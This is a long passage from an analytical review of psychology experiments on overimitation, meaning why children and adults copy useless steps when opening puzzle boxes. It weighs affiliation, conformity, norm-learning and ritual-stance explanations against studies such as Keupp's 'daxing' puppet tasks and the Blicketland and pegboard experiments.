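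The results fit this only partly. At first, children copied both adults well above the baseline, with no significant difference. After the short method, copying fell in both groups and remained significantly above the baseline only for the helper's long method. But the two groups still didn't differ significantly, and the fall was no steeper in one than in the other, as Schleihauf and Hoehl acknowledge. With averages as close as 1.21 and 0.97, it means little that only one was significantly above the baseline.

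The similar copying at the start is also only weak evidence that children ignored the adult's character. The gap between 2.14 and 1.61 is nearly half a standard deviation, in the direction affiliation predicts. Schleihauf and Hoehl chose their sample size to detect effects of 0.6 standard deviations or more, so they could easily have missed a real preference for the helper.

The kind of action made a much clearer difference, as in the 2014 experiment with the talkative and silent adults. This time, a statistical model estimated the probability of copying at 55.8% for the lever and the button, which were on the box, and 9.6% for the clapping and the tapping, which didn't touch it. Some of this was probably curiosity, because half of the baseline children pushed the lever without seeing anyone do it. The button is better evidence of copying, because only 3 of the 28 baseline children pressed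 it, compared with 45 of the 61 who had just seen the long method. Of the 28 children who watched the helper first, only 6 copied her clapping.

### What most people do

Nielsen and Blank's design can also test for conformity, because some participants see both demonstrators use the irrelevant actions and others see only one do so. McGuigan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 84 adults and a clear box, and varied who handed over the box. They also added conditions in which both demonstrators stayed or both left, saying that one had to take a phone call. The table gives the average number of irrelevant actions, out of five.

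| What participants had seen | Both stayed | One stayed | Both left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two demonstrations with irrelevant actions | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| One with and one without | 0.7 | 0.9 if the inefficient demonstrator stayed, 0.8 if the efficient one did | 1.7 |

Unlike the children in Nielsen and Blank's study, the adults didn't match the demonstrator who stayed. Whether they had seen a shorter method mattered far more. The drop from about 4 to 2.8 when both demonstrators left wasn't significant, but it may be real, since each condition had only about a dozen people.

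Seeing a shorter method doesn't always stop adults from overimitating, though. McGuigan and colleagues showed another 31 students three inefficient demonstrations and one efficient one. Students who saw four different people averaged 3.2 irrelevant actions. Those who saw only two people, one of whom repeated the inefficient method three times, averaged 2.4. An experimenter then pointed to a second box and asked each student to check whether it contained a reward for the next participant. The averages fell to 0.5 and 0.1.

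These students evidently knew the extra steps did nothing. McGuigan and colleagues conclude that they were conforming to the majority for social reasons, out of an evolved bias towards common behaviour. But when one person repeats a method three times and another uses a different method once, there is no majority of people to conform to. The students may have inferred from the repetition what the experimenters wanted, especially as the instructions were "watch this" and "now it's your turn". If so, they were cooperating with the experimenters, and would naturally stop copying once they thought the experiment was over.

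#### Four women and a sliding door

Evans, Laland and colleagues (2017), in *Selective copying of the majority suggests children are broadly “optimal-” rather than “over-” imitators*, separated how many people used a method from how many times children saw it. They tested 252 children aged four to six at British science centres. Most watched a video of four women taking turns to get a capsule containing a sticker out of a clear box. The irrelevant action was to slide a door open and shut twice before releasing the capsule. Whenever the women were split three to one, the woman in the minority demonstrated her method three times, so children saw each method equally often.

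When all four women slid the door, 86% of the children slid it on their first attempt, compared with 41% when three of the four women did and 14% when only one did. The baseline was 16%. Children also stopped copying sooner when the women disagreed. Of those who saw all four women slide the door, 70% slid it on all three of their attempts, compared with 21% of those who saw three women do it.

Children of this age tend to follow a majority. When the women used different handles that worked equally well, 76% of the children chose the one that three of the women had used. But the children showed no preference for the majority when it wasted effort. Evans and colleagues therefore call children "broadly optimal" imitators, who combine what they see people do with what they know about the box.

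This pattern is hard to explain with one motive. Three women who slid the door had considerably more influence than one. If children had copied only because they thought the door mattered, seeing one woman succeed without sliding it should have brought copying down to the baseline, whether she was one of four or one of two. If they had only wanted to match the majority, three out of four should have been enough. A single dissenter seems to have both shown that the step was unnecessary and made it easier to leave out. Adults in Asch's conformity experiments were also much less likely to go along with a wrong answer if one other person disagreed with it.

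However, "optimal" overstates how well the children did. It assumes that they wanted only the sticker, and even then, 86% of them performed a useless step when everyone else had. Evans and colleagues suggest that they may have reasoned that if everyone does it this way, there must be a good reason. The 41% figure is not significantly below half, so the experiment showed only that children don't reliably follow an inefficient majority, not that they prefer an efficient minority.

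If people copied at these rates outside the laboratory, useless steps would soon disappear. Suppose everyone in a group slides the door, and each new generation's rate of copying depends on the share of people it sees doing so. Using linear interpolation between the three measured rates, the share who slide the door would fall from 100% to 86%, then to 61%, 33% and finally 19%, close to the baseline. This is only an illustration, but it shows why Evans and colleagues think useless steps need something else to sustain them, such as teaching or punishment.

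Onlookers' approval may be enough to lead children to copy an inefficient method. Evans, Burdett and colleagues (2021), in *When does it pay to follow the crowd?*, again showed 4- and 6-year-olds an inefficient majority and an efficient minority, but added onlookers to the video. The children copied the minority more often when the onlookers watched neutrally, but copied the majority more often when the onlookers approved of the majority and disapproved of the minority. The onlookers told the children nothing about how the box worked, but may have taught them what makes people popular or what people consider correct. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

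McGuigan and Robertson's results also suggest that the number of peers who perform an action can influence whether children copy it, even when friendship does not. The children who were unaffected by which peer stayed in the room began to copy the irrelevant actions after they had seen more peers perform them, but stopped when they had a turn in private.

### A stranger at the zoo

If people overimitate to please a demonstrator or satisfy an experimenter, they should stop when neither seems to be present. Whiten and colleagues designed their zoo exhibit to test this. When a visitor was busy with the neighbouring activity, the confederate opened the box once, laughed at the note inside, put everything back and walked off to another exhibit. She didn't teach the visitor anything or invite them to try. Afterwards, the visitors confirmed that they had taken her for another member of the public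 and hadn't known anyone was watching them.

Of the 100 people who saw the demonstrator open the box, 84 performed all or part of the useless sequence, compared with 18 of the 121 who hadn't seen anyone open it. Adults copied about as much as children. Of the 84 who removed the bolts, 78 used the demonstrator's method, either pushing or dragging. The groups weren't strictly random, because visitors who reached the box before the demonstration could start joined the comparison group. These visitors may have been more independent, but that could hardly explain such a large difference.

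Whiten and colleagues conclude that social motives are unlikely to explain this copying. They also doubt that visitors took the sequence for a norm, because each visitor saw only one person perform it once, with no hint that it was the proper way. They favour the "copy all, refine later" account and think the automatic causal encoding account is too rigid, since 16 of the 100 visitors left out every irrelevant action.

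Over and Carpenter's account, published three years before the zoo study, suggests a reply. If people can feel pressure to fit in when nobody is exerting it, they can want to fit in without an audience. Someone in the habit of doing as others do might copy a stranger who will never know. The zoo was also public, and a visitor who doesn't suspect an experiment may still care how they look to other visitors.

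This reply is plausible, but it makes the conformity explanation harder to test. The best evidence for conformity is that it disappears in private, as it did with Haun and Tomasello's 4-year-olds, McGuigan and Robertson's children and the students who checked the second box. If conformity can also continue when nobody is watching, then neither stopping nor continuing in private counts against it. The zoo visitors had also seen only the long method, while the students and McGuigan and Robertson's children had seen someone use a shorter one. The visitors may have copied the long method simply because it was the only one they knew would work. That would explain why they copied without an audience, even if they didn't believe that each step was necessary.

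The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people don't need a relationship with the demonstrator to overimitate. It doesn't rule out that they copied because they vaguely sensed this was how the game should be played. A puzzle box in a row of exhibits looks as if there is a right way to play with it, and watching one stranger may be enough to suggest what it is.

### Acting together, and copying at home

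More recent experiments have looked for situations in which social motives should be stronger. Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025), in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation*, expected children to copy more when two adults worked together, because joint activity might make an odd step look like a shared custom. They tested 101 children aged three to six in Vienna and Budapest. The children watched either one adult open a large wooden box alone or two adults open it together, each working on one side. Partway through, one or both adults touched the front of the box with a T-shaped stick, which did nothing. Children who had watched two adults then opened the box with one of them.

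The expected increase did not appear. The children copied the stick action in 58% of cases after watching one adult and 49% after watching two, which was not a significant difference. Whether the action required coordination made no difference either. Rizvanović and colleagues suspect that the joint demonstration wasn't very convincing, since the adults avoided looking at each other and only one of them retrieved the prize. The child's partner also waited for her to pick up the stick first, which she might have taken as a sign of doubt. Because the box was opaque and there was no baseline group, it isn't clear how much of the copying was overimitation.

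In *Watch me*, Bach and Pauen (2025) asked 160 German children aged four and five to get a cookie out of a clear screw-top jar after an adult had shown them how, with some useless actions added. The adult was either an unfamiliar experimenter in a laboratory or the child's own caregiver at home, and either did or didn't use normative language about how it should be done. Neither the setting nor the wording had a significant effect by itself, but the normative wording increased overimitation in the laboratory but not at home.

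Overall, children did not copy their caregivers more faithfully than unfamiliar adults, which counts against the idea that children copy most faithfully the people they love most. But a child may have less need to win over a parent, whose affection she can take for granted, than an adult she has just met. The place and the person changed together, so it isn't clear which mattered. Children may also have heard "this is how it should be done" so often at home that it no longer made them pay special attention.

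### What affiliation leaves unexplained

Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) describe the affiliation account as the view that children copy an irrelevant action because they want to affiliate with someone, typically the demonstrator. This could explain why a child performs the action herself. It is less clear why preschoolers often protest when a puppet leaves the action out, even if the puppet gets the reward. They may be taking the demonstrator's side. If not, they seem to think the puppet has done something wrong, which a wish to affiliate doesn't imply.

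Differences between tasks are also a problem for the account. Children copied the same adult in the same demonstration far more when she pressed a button than when she clapped, and three women influenced which handle children used more than whether they used the door at all. *Imitation following non-functional, non-normative and counter-intuitive action demonstrations* reports a similar contrast among 80 children aged four to seven. They copied actions that served no function more than actions that broke a norm or defied intuition. Older children copied more of the useless actions than younger ones did, but fewer of the other two kinds. If a general wish to be like the demonstrator grew or faded with age, it would have affected all three in the same way.

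## Copying as learning how things ought to be done

A child who tells a puppet off for skipping a useless step seems to think the puppet has made a mistake. If so, she has learned a norm, a shared standard of how something ought to be done. A norm is more than a regularity. If a neighbour who always walks her dog at eight goes out at nine, people may be surprised, but she has done nothing wrong. A footballer who carries the ball into the goal in his hands has broken a rule, even if doing so works well. Hoehl and colleagues describe norms as standards that people in an activity expect one another to meet. Those who don't meet them have made an error, and others may correct them.

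Norms depend on the activity. Keupp, Behne and colleagues (2015) point out in *Over-imitation is not automatic* that touching the ball with a hand is allowed in handball but not in soccer. On this account, a child who pokes a rod into the top of a clear box may know that this does nothing to free the sticker. She does it because she thinks it is part of how one opens such a box.

### Planning a step without knowing why

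According to Hoehl and colleagues, Kenward, Karlsson and Persson (2011) were the first to explicitly connect overimitation with norms. In their experiment, mentioned earlier, 5-year-olds could explain the necessary step but not the useless one. Most of the children still planned to perform both, and many weren't sure whether they needed the useless step to get the reward.

These plans would make sense if the children saw the useless step as a norm, since people often follow norms they can't explain, such as putting the fork on the left. But people who are unsure whether a step matters may also include it just in case, as "copy all, refine later" suggests. Kenward and colleagues acknowledged that children may know more than they can put into words.

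Children's reactions to someone else's omission are more informative. Kenward's *Over-imitating preschoolers believe unnecessary actions are normative* (2012) reported that children criticized a third party who left out an unnecessary action. The children may not have known whether the action was required for a practical reason, as in "you have to wear a coat", or by convention, as in "you have to shake hands". Hoehl and colleagues conclude that preschoolers can believe people ought to perform a useless action without being able to say which kind of reason applies.

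### Ringing the bell and daxing

Suppose an adult turns a clock hand on a separate box (action A) and then lifts barriers so that a marble rolls down a ramp (action B) and rings a bell (effect E). Only B causes E. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, argue that children can divide this sequence into meaningful parts in more than one way. If a child takes the activity to be "bring about E", any way of ringing the bell will do, so A is optional. If she takes it to be "do A, B, E", leaving out A is an error, even though the bell still rings.

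The longer activity includes the shorter one. Anyone who does A, B, E has also rung the bell, but someone who rings the bell may not have done A, B, E. The same performance can therefore be correct under one description and mistaken under the other. Suppose the adult called the longer activity "daxing":

| What someone does | If the task is to ring the bell | If the task is to dax |
|---|---|---|
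| Turns the clock hand and releases the marble; the bell rings | Correct, with an optional extra | Correct |
| Only releases the marble; the bell rings | Correct | Mistake |
| Only turns the clock hand; the bell is silent | Mistake | Mistake |

A made-up name can change how a child interprets the sequence. If the adult says "I'm going to ring the bell," the child knows which result matters and can treat everything else as a means to it. If the adult instead says "I'm going to dax," the child has to work out what daxing is from what the adult does. Because the adult turns the clock hand every time, the child may conclude that turning it is part of daxing.

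The rival accounts predict different reactions when somebody rings the bell without turning the clock hand. A child who thought the clock hand was necessary might object beforehand, but should realize she was wrong once the bell rings. A child who copied to be like the adult has no obvious reason to care what anyone else does. But a child who thinks turning the clock hand is part of the activity may still object after the bell has rung, because that part was left out.

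#### Telling a puppet that it went wrong

Keupp and colleagues tested these predictions in 2013 with 48 three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds. Each child played three games of this kind, in which the irrelevant action was always on a separate object. In the method condition, the experimenter first showed the child what the main apparatus could do, such as ring bells. She then said she would show the child something else, announced that she was going to "dax", and performed the whole sequence twice. In the goal condition, she skipped the first demonstration, said only that she was going to ring the bells, and performed the whole sequence twice.

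The child had a turn while the experimenter looked away and pretended to write. A puppet then played twice, once with the irrelevant action and once without it. The experimenter looked away again during each of the puppet's turns, then asked the child whether the puppet had done it correctly. Finally, the child had another turn.

Every child copied an irrelevant action at least once on the first round of turns, and all but one did so on the second. Copying fell somewhat after the children had seen the puppet succeed without the extra step, but remained high. The two conditions did not differ significantly.

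Keupp and colleagues found that children protested on 29% of the turns in which the puppet left out the irrelevant action, and about half of the children protested at least once. They hardly ever protested when the puppet included the action. In 84% of clear protests, they used explicitly normative language, such as "No, you must do it like this". Protest was more common in the method condition, even when the researchers counted only what children said after the puppet had produced the effect.

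Only the older children's answers to the experimenter showed a similar pattern. In both conditions, five-year-olds called the omission wrong and the full sequence right more often than the 25% expected from guessing, especially in the method condition. Three-year-olds did not reliably exceed chance in either condition. Many of them called everything the puppet did correct, perhaps because they found the question hard.

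The protests after the bell had rung are hard to explain by a mistaken belief about how to ring it. The children in the method condition had first seen what the main apparatus could do by itself, so they had more reason than the others to realize that the clock hand was unnecessary, yet they objected more when the puppet ignored it. The causal explanation could still hold if the children believed in some invisible effect, as people may when they perform a ritual for their ancestors. Keupp and colleagues consider this far-fetched, since nothing suggests that the children held magical beliefs about these games.

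The experiment is less informative about how often children copy because of a norm. About half never protested, although all of them had copied. They may have been shy, or may have seen the extra step as a quirk worth imitating but not binding on anybody else. Keupp and colleagues compare the second possibility to copying a footballer's goal celebration. The warm-up may also have increased protest, since the puppet made mistakes in other games to encourage the children to step in. But the warm-up doesn't explain why they protested almost only when the puppet left something out, or why they protested more in the method condition.

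#### Finishing the puzzle or daxing

The norm account implies that the method condition should also increase copying, but nearly all the children copied anyway, so there was little room for an increase. In 2015, Keupp and colleagues therefore tried to make copying less automatic. They first gave 32 preschoolers, aged three to five, training much like that of Lyons and colleagues, with a warning that the experimenter would sometimes do "extra and silly" things.

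The experimenter then gave each child four tasks, which she presented as jobs that needed doing. In one, she first put two loose pieces into a puzzle whose other pieces were under clear cups. She said she was going to dax, performed an irrelevant action, removed a Velcro strip, turned over a cup and put the piece in place. She then asked the child either to dax or to produce the ordinary result, such as finishing the puzzle. Every child received each kind of instruction on two tasks.

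The children copied the irrelevant action less when told to produce the ordinary result than when told to dax. In a second study, a puppet received the instructions, and children criticized it less for omitting the action when it had been told to produce the result.

The children couldn't have solved this just by linking each phrase to a sequence they had seen. They had only seen the experimenter open a cup as part of daxing, but when they had to finish the puzzle, they could open the cup without the other actions. This is hard to reconcile with automatic causal encoding, because a child who had stored the extra action as necessary for getting at the piece would perform it under either instruction.

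However, the result doesn't show what children do without the label. Telling a child to dax is close to telling them to repeat the procedure, and most puzzle-box experiments don't name the procedure. The account can explain those experiments only if children look for norms without much encouragement.

There is some evidence that children see norms too readily. In the 2013 experiment, they sometimes protested even when the adult had only talked about ringing the bells. Keupp and colleagues call this possible over-readiness "promiscuous normativity", after "promiscuous teleology", children's tendency to assume too quickly that things have a function. Butler et al. (2015) also cite work by Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello in which children merely saw a knowledgeable person use an object in a particular way. The children expected others to use it that way too and protested if they didn't, although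 nobody had taught them or told them it was the right way.

### When copying has a cost

People usually give up a convention if following it would hurt somebody. If children copy useless steps because they think they ought to, they should copy less when a stronger obligation conflicts with copying. Keupp, Bancken and others tested this in 2016 by making the irrelevant action destroy something that mattered to another person. Hoehl and colleagues report that children copied the action less when it destroyed a valuable item belonging to the experimenter, whether the adult had presented the sequence as a convention or as a way to get a result. When the action did no such harm, children copied more in the conventional version.

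The damage the action caused also changed what children criticized in a puppet, both when it left the action out and when it performed it. This suggests that children may have weighed the convention against the rule that one shouldn't damage other people's things when judging the puppet, as well as when deciding what to do themselves.

Hoehl and colleagues argue that a wish to affiliate can't by itself explain why it mattered to children that an action would destroy something the experimenter valued. That seems too strong for the children's own copying, because a child who wants the experimenter to like her has good reason not to destroy it. The criticism of the puppet is better evidence for a norm. So is the difference between the conventional and instrumental versions, since a wish to affiliate doesn't clearly explain why children would copy the same actions more when an adult presents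 them as a convention.

Disadvantages to the child herself have been less effective in stopping her. Lyons and colleagues' participants kept using a slow method even though it made them lose races to an orangutan puppet. Hoehl and colleagues explain this as playing fair. But Keupp and colleagues noted in 2013 that competitive games also have a norm of trying to win, which should lead children to drop useless steps and perhaps to criticize anyone who includes them. The norm account could therefore explain either result of the race, unless researchers find out beforehand which rule the children think applies. They could, for example, ask the children whether an orangutan that skipped the steps had cheated.

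People may also give up less by copying than it seems. In another experiment, children missed out on a larger reward because they copied an adult. But children who learned by trial and error did no better, so the children who copied had lost little by it. To show that someone is giving something up to follow a norm, an experiment has to establish what they would have gained by not following it.

### Customs in Blicketland

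If children infer the point of an action from the way an adult introduces it, changing a few words of the introduction should change how much they copy. Clay, Over and Tennie tested this in *What drives young children to over-imitate?* (2018) with 167 children aged four to six at a science museum in Birmingham. An experimenter told each child about a faraway country called Blicketland, then introduced a closed box in one of three ways.

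In the normative version, she said people in Blicketland "have ways to do things" and that she would show how they opened the box. In the instrumental version, she said people there made things work differently and that she would like to open the lid. In the communicative version, she said people there talked with their hands and bodies and that she would use their language to ask a colleague to open the box.

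She then performed two odd actions with each box. With one, she presented her elbow and made a sawing movement with her hand. With the other, she traced circles with a finger and lowered her forehead. Some children saw her touch the box, while others saw her do everything just above it. In every version, her colleague then opened the box. The child received an identical closed box and heard "Now your turn". Scores ranged from zero for only opening both boxes to eight for copying all four actions perfectly.

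The averages below combine the hand and body actions and give equal weight to the versions with and without touching.

| How the adult introduced the actions | Age 4 | Age 5 | Age 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the way people do things there | 3.4 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| As a language | 1.4 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| As a way to make things work | 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

At age four, the children copied about as much when the adult had described a custom (the normative context) as when she had talked about making things work (the instrumental context). By six, they copied more than twice as much in the normative context. Clay and colleagues conclude that younger children were more likely to imitate in the instrumental context and older ones in the normative context. The claim about younger children is less convincing than the one about older children, because the instrumental scores fell only slightly with age, while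 the normative scores doubled.

The communicative scores also rose steeply with age, and Clay and colleagues found no significant difference between the age effects in the communicative and normative versions. This makes sense if children treat a language as a kind of convention. A greeting gesture works only if people make it in the accepted way, so it has a correct form even though its purpose is to communicate.

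Overall, children copied hand movements more than movements of the elbow or forehead, but they copied the elbow and forehead movements more in the normative version than in the other two. Touching a lid with the forehead is an unlikely way to open a box and an unusual way to ask someone else to open it, but it is no stranger than many real customs.

The instrumental version wasn't a clean test of copying without a norm. Children were told that people in a strange country make things work differently, so younger children may have believed that an elbow could open a box there, especially as the box then opened. The normative version was also limited, because the adult described what people in Blicketland do but never said that anyone had to do it. The children might have been following a regularity without thinking that the locals would be wrong to do otherwise. Clay and colleagues measured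 copying but not protest, so their results show that children respond to hints of a custom, but not whether they consider it binding.

### Loyalty to the demonstrator

The main evidence that children think a useless step is binding is that they protest when a puppet leaves it out, but they may simply be taking the adult's side. Keupp and colleagues replied in 2013 that the affiliation account can explain the protest only by assuming that the child thinks everyone ought to be like the adult, which nothing else in the account requires.

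Hoehl and colleagues further argue that even if the child corrects the puppet because she expects the adult to approve, she must think that the adult wants others to perform the step and would like to see them corrected. That already amounts to thinking that the adult regards the step as something people ought to do.

This reply moves rather quickly from what one adult wants to what everybody ought to do. A child can tell her brother "Mum wants the shoes by the door" without thinking that shoes belong by the door in every house. When the experimenter announced that she was going to dax, children may have learned how *she* liked to play and then defended her wishes rather than a general rule.

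The comparison between the conditions doesn't fully exclude the possibility that children were defending the adult's wishes. The same adult performed the same sequence in both, so children protesting out of loyalty to her should have protested equally, and they didn't. But children in the method condition also had more reason to think she cared about the procedure. They kept protesting while she was looking away, though she was still in the room and could presumably hear them. A better test would be for the experimenter to say she personally didn't mind whether anyone turned the clock hand. Children should then stop objecting if they had been defending her wishes, but still say the puppet had done it wrong if they thought turning the hand was part of daxing.

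The two explanations may overlap. Keupp and colleagues suggested in 2015 that the affiliation account might be a special case of their own, in which the child performs A to please somebody. Hoehl and colleagues likewise allow that a child may perform the whole sequence because the demonstrator prefers it. This makes the parsing account more realistic but harder to test. If any motive for including A counts as a reason to treat A, B, E as the activity, then a child's including A is no longer evidence for a norm over a preference, and only her expectations of other people can provide that evidence.

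### The rules of a laboratory game

A laboratory visit may itself suggest to a child that there are rules. An adult she has never met brings out a strange toy, performs a careful sequence of actions and says it is her turn. Hoehl and colleagues point out that she might well conclude that she is expected to do more than get the reward. She may copy every step to show that she was paying attention. The more obviously useless a step is, the more she may wonder why the adult included it, and conclude that she is meant to do it too.

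Play may have a similar effect, because games have rules and don't need to be efficient. In a 2012 experiment by Nielsen, Cucchiaro and Mohamedally, children in a chain copied irrelevant actions from one another more faithfully when the first demonstration had been playful than when it had been serious. Keupp and colleagues' 2013 tasks were openly games, played with a puppet, so they were well suited to making children think about rules.

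If the children copied because they thought the game had rules, the norm account is right about why they copied, even if the experimenters created that impression. But in that case, their behaviour is weaker evidence of how readily they see norms elsewhere. The 2015 experiment partly answers this objection, because the experimenter presented the tasks as jobs to finish and warned the children about silly actions, and they still distinguished daxing from getting the job done. But these children were also following the instructions of an adult running a study.

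Whiten and colleagues' zoo exhibit avoided that problem, since visitors copied a stranger without knowing they were in an experiment. Hoehl and colleagues accept this as evidence that overimitation isn't just a product of the laboratory, but they think social expectations may still inflate the rates measured there. The zoo study also recorded only what visitors did with the box themselves, so it doesn't show whether they would have corrected a companion who left the bolts in place and went straight for the reward.

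## The ritual stance and the instrumental stance

If a visitor to the zoo exhibit thought removing the bolts was part of the proper procedure, something about the actions or the setting must have suggested it, since nobody had told him so. Anthropologists faced a similar question long before psychologists used clear boxes to study imitation, because much of what people do in temples, at weddings and at the dinner table has no visible physical purpose, yet newcomers learn to do it.

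### From Jain temples to the laboratory

In 1994 the anthropologists Humphrey and Laidlaw published a study of puja, the acts of worship that Jains in India direct towards idols. Worshippers may, for example, bathe the idol or place a flower on it. In *Tradition and invention*, Jagiello, Heyes and Whitehouse (2022) describe the different reasons worshippers gave for placing the flower. Some wanted their spiritual knowledge to blossom as a flower does, while others said the scent made worship more pleasant. Still others said the act meant nothing and was simply what Jain worshippers do.

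Humphrey and Laidlaw concluded that the meaning people intend by a ritual act is not built into the act. When a woman kneels beside a bicycle, we can usually tell why from what she is trying to repair, but if she kneels in church, her own aims don't explain why kneeling is correct there. The reason seems to come from elsewhere, such as tradition, the ancestors or a god.

Boyer and Liénard (2006) wrote about a related feature of ritual, goal demotion, a term that researchers now use in two ways. Zhao, Fong and colleagues (2023), in *Children's distinct drive to reproduce costly rituals*, illustrate the first with somebody wiping a surface. The immediate goal, cleaning the surface, is clear. But if the person always wipes from left to right and then up and down, humming quietly, an onlooker can't tell what that particular way of wiping is for. Jagiello and colleagues use the term for a sequence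 with no salient goal at all. Getting a sticker out of a puzzle box is a very salient goal, so tapping inside the top hole involves goal demotion only in the first sense.

Liénard and Boyer also proposed an explanation for why onlookers watch such actions so closely. People normally see what others do as whole acts, such as cleaning a glass. If somebody raises a glass and a cloth and makes rubbing motions without bringing the two together, the onlooker's expectation fails, and she attends to the separate gestures instead. On this view, close attention to ritual is a side effect of how people make sense of ordinary actions.

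The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse developed these ideas into a theory of how people learn. With the psychologists Cristine Legare and Patricia Herrmann, he distinguished two stances a learner can take towards the same action. *Stick to the script* (Herrmann, Legare and colleagues, 2013) defines the instrumental stance as looking for a physical cause that explains the action, and the ritual stance as looking for a cultural convention that explains it. Someone may light a candle to look for a lost object in the dark or to mourn a death, and an onlooker may need the context to tell which.

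An action can be causally opaque in either stance, but the stances differ in whether the learner assumes that it has a physical explanation. A passenger who knows nothing about engines can't see why the driver moves the gear stick, but she assumes that a mechanic could explain it. In Whitehouse's terms, she takes the opacity to be resolvable. In the ritual stance, the learner assumes that there is no physical explanation to find. This resembles the earlier distinction between a hidden mechanism and no mechanism, except that it depends on what the learner believes. Jagiello and colleagues retell a story about a woman named Sylvia who always cut both ends off a ham before roasting it because her mother had done so. Her mother had done it because her tin was too small. Sylvia could have taken the instrumental stance and assumed that the cut let the juices out, or taken the ritual stance and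 assumed that this was simply how her family prepared ham.

#### What is supposed to trigger the ritual stance

Zhao and colleagues describe ritual actions as repetitive, rigid, formal and redundant, with no obvious connection to an outcome. Watson-Jones, Legare and colleagues (2014), in *Task-specific effects of ostracism on imitative fidelity in early childhood*, add that a sequence can end with everything where it began, so there is no new result that could have been the goal. A learner may also suspect a convention when several people do the same thing in unison, or when somebody says that this is how it is done. An obvious goal and a seemingly skilled demonstrator are thought to encourage the instrumental stance instead.

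None of these cues is reliable alone. A surgeon scrubbing her hands follows a rigid, repetitive routine, and her hands may look much the same afterwards, but the routine has a physical purpose. The theory therefore needs evidence that learners respond to the cues, and that they do so because they infer a convention.

### Two people in unison

Herrmann and colleagues tested two of the social cues with 259 children aged three to six from an American university town. The children watched videos of one or two demonstrators with a mallet and a pegboard. They pushed up a yellow peg and then a red one, tapped with the mallet, pushed up a green peg, then pushed it back down by hand. Before each video, the experimenter said either "She always does it this way" or "She gets pegs up". Each child then had a minute with the pegboard, and nobody told them to copy. The score, out of six, counted the correct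 actions in the correct order.

Afterwards the experimenter asked whether they had done it the same way or differently, and why. The last two columns of the table give the percentage who said they had done it the same way and offered a conventional reason, such as "Because I have to do what she does".

| Demonstration | Mean score | Conventional reason after "She gets pegs up" | Conventional reason after "She always does it this way" |
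|---|---|---|---|
| One person, twice | 2.48 | 14% | 26% |
| Two people in turn, once each | 3.15 | 30% | 53% |
| Two people in unison, twice | 3.96 | 33% | 56% |
| Two people in unison, once | 3.89 | 39% | 69% |

Children copied more faithfully after seeing two people act in unison than after seeing the same two demonstrations one after the other. Repeating the synchronized performance made no difference, so the number of demonstrations can't explain the effect. Two people who make the same odd movements at the same moment are unlikely to have come up with them independently, and a shared rule is a natural explanation. But people also move in unison for physical reasons, as rowers do. The synchronized demonstration may also simply have been more interesting to watch.

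The wording also affected scores, which averaged 3.71 after "She always does it this way" and 3.10 after "She gets pegs up". However, the second sentence gave children a different task. Someone who wants to get pegs up has no reason to push the green one down again or to begin with the yellow one, yet both actions raised the score. This is much like Keupp and colleagues' comparison between daxing and finishing a puzzle. The children may have kept to whatever task the adult named, without forming a view about whether the actions had a physical explanation.

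Herrmann and colleagues analyzed each kind of demonstration separately and found that the wording had a reliable effect only after a single demonstrator, with scores of 3.05 and 2.00. Perhaps two demonstrators already suggested a convention, so the wording added little. This explanation is tentative because the wording's effect did not differ significantly between the kinds of demonstration.

The children's reasons are the most direct evidence that they thought about convention, but the statistical comparisons included only 124 of the 259 children. These were the children who claimed to have copied and gave a conventional reason, and those who claimed to have done something different because they wanted to. A child who says "I have to do what she does" may also have a custom in mind, or may just think that the experimenter expects to be copied.

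### When everything ends where it began

Watson-Jones and colleagues varied the action instead of the introduction. Their 96 participants, also aged three to six, watched a 40-second video in which a woman tapped a blue cube twice on a peg, put it back and pressed her fists together. She did the same with an orange sphere and a different peg. In the version shown to half the children, she then used a purple object to slide open the lid of a silver box, put the object back and closed the lid, so that everything ended where it had started. In the other version, she used a red pipe that had been out of sight to open the lid, put the pipe inside and closed the lid. The tapping was useless in both versions, but only the second left a visible result.

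Children copied an average of 5.17 out of seven elements when the sequence returned to its starting point, and 3.56 when it ended with the pipe in the box. This fits the ritual stance, but a simpler explanation is possible. A child who has seen a pipe go into a box can reproduce that result and ignore the rest, as an emulator would. If nothing has changed by the end, there is no result to reproduce, so the child can only copy the woman's movements. The child may then treat the movements as the goal without thinking about anyone's customs.

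The findings on hand gestures also fit the theory poorly. Pressing the fists together was the most ritual-looking part of the video, since it involved no object and changed nothing. But only 5% of the children copied it, so Watson-Jones and colleagues left it out of the score. Schleihauf and Hoehl likewise found that children rarely copied clapping. If the absence of a physical purpose were enough to prompt faithful copying, these gestures should have been among the actions children copied most. The children may have found the objects more interesting than the woman's hands.

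#### After being left out

Before the video, each child also watched a short animation. In one version, three pentagons repeatedly moved away from a fourth that tried to join them, and in the other, four pentagons moved around together. Watson-Jones and colleagues expected children who had watched the exclusion to copy more, especially when the sequence looked conventional, because people show they belong to a group by following its conventions.

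The children copied more after watching the exclusion, scoring 4.73 against 4.00. But the evidence that exclusion matters more for conventions is weak. When the two sequences were analyzed separately, the difference was significant only for the one that returned to its starting point, but a direct test of whether the two effects differed was far from significant (F = 0.089). The result therefore supports a general link between exclusion and copying, much like Over and Carpenter's earlier experiment with a cartoon about ostracism.

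Over and Carpenter's experiment gives somewhat better evidence that the kind of action matters. Children who had watched the cartoon about ostracism were more likely than others to roll the tool between their hands, which did nothing, but no more likely to hold it at the demonstrated angle when they used it to turn on a light. In a later experiment, Watson-Jones, Whitehouse and Legare (2016) had children play a virtual ball game in which the other players included or excluded them. Children excluded by their own group copied an opaque action most accurately, doing better than both children included by their own group and children excluded by another group.

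Jagiello and colleagues argue that Liénard and Boyer's account can't explain these results. If people copy opaque gestures closely only because the gestures catch their attention, having just been left out of a game shouldn't affect how closely they copy. This is a reasonable argument against attention as the whole explanation, but exclusion could also make children more alert or eager to try harder, which would improve their copying of a long, puzzling sequence more than of a simple result. Jagiello and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing whether children also copy opaque actions more closely when something other than exclusion has raised their arousal.

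### Paying for a ritual

Other experiments changed the goal or the wording. Legare and others (2015) reported that children copy more faithfully when a demonstration suggests a convention, and pay more attention to what works when the demonstration doesn't suggest one. Nielsen, Tomaselli and Kapitány (2018) found that !Xun and Khwe children in Platfontein, South Africa, copied ritual-like actions closely, and that goal demotion increases copying.

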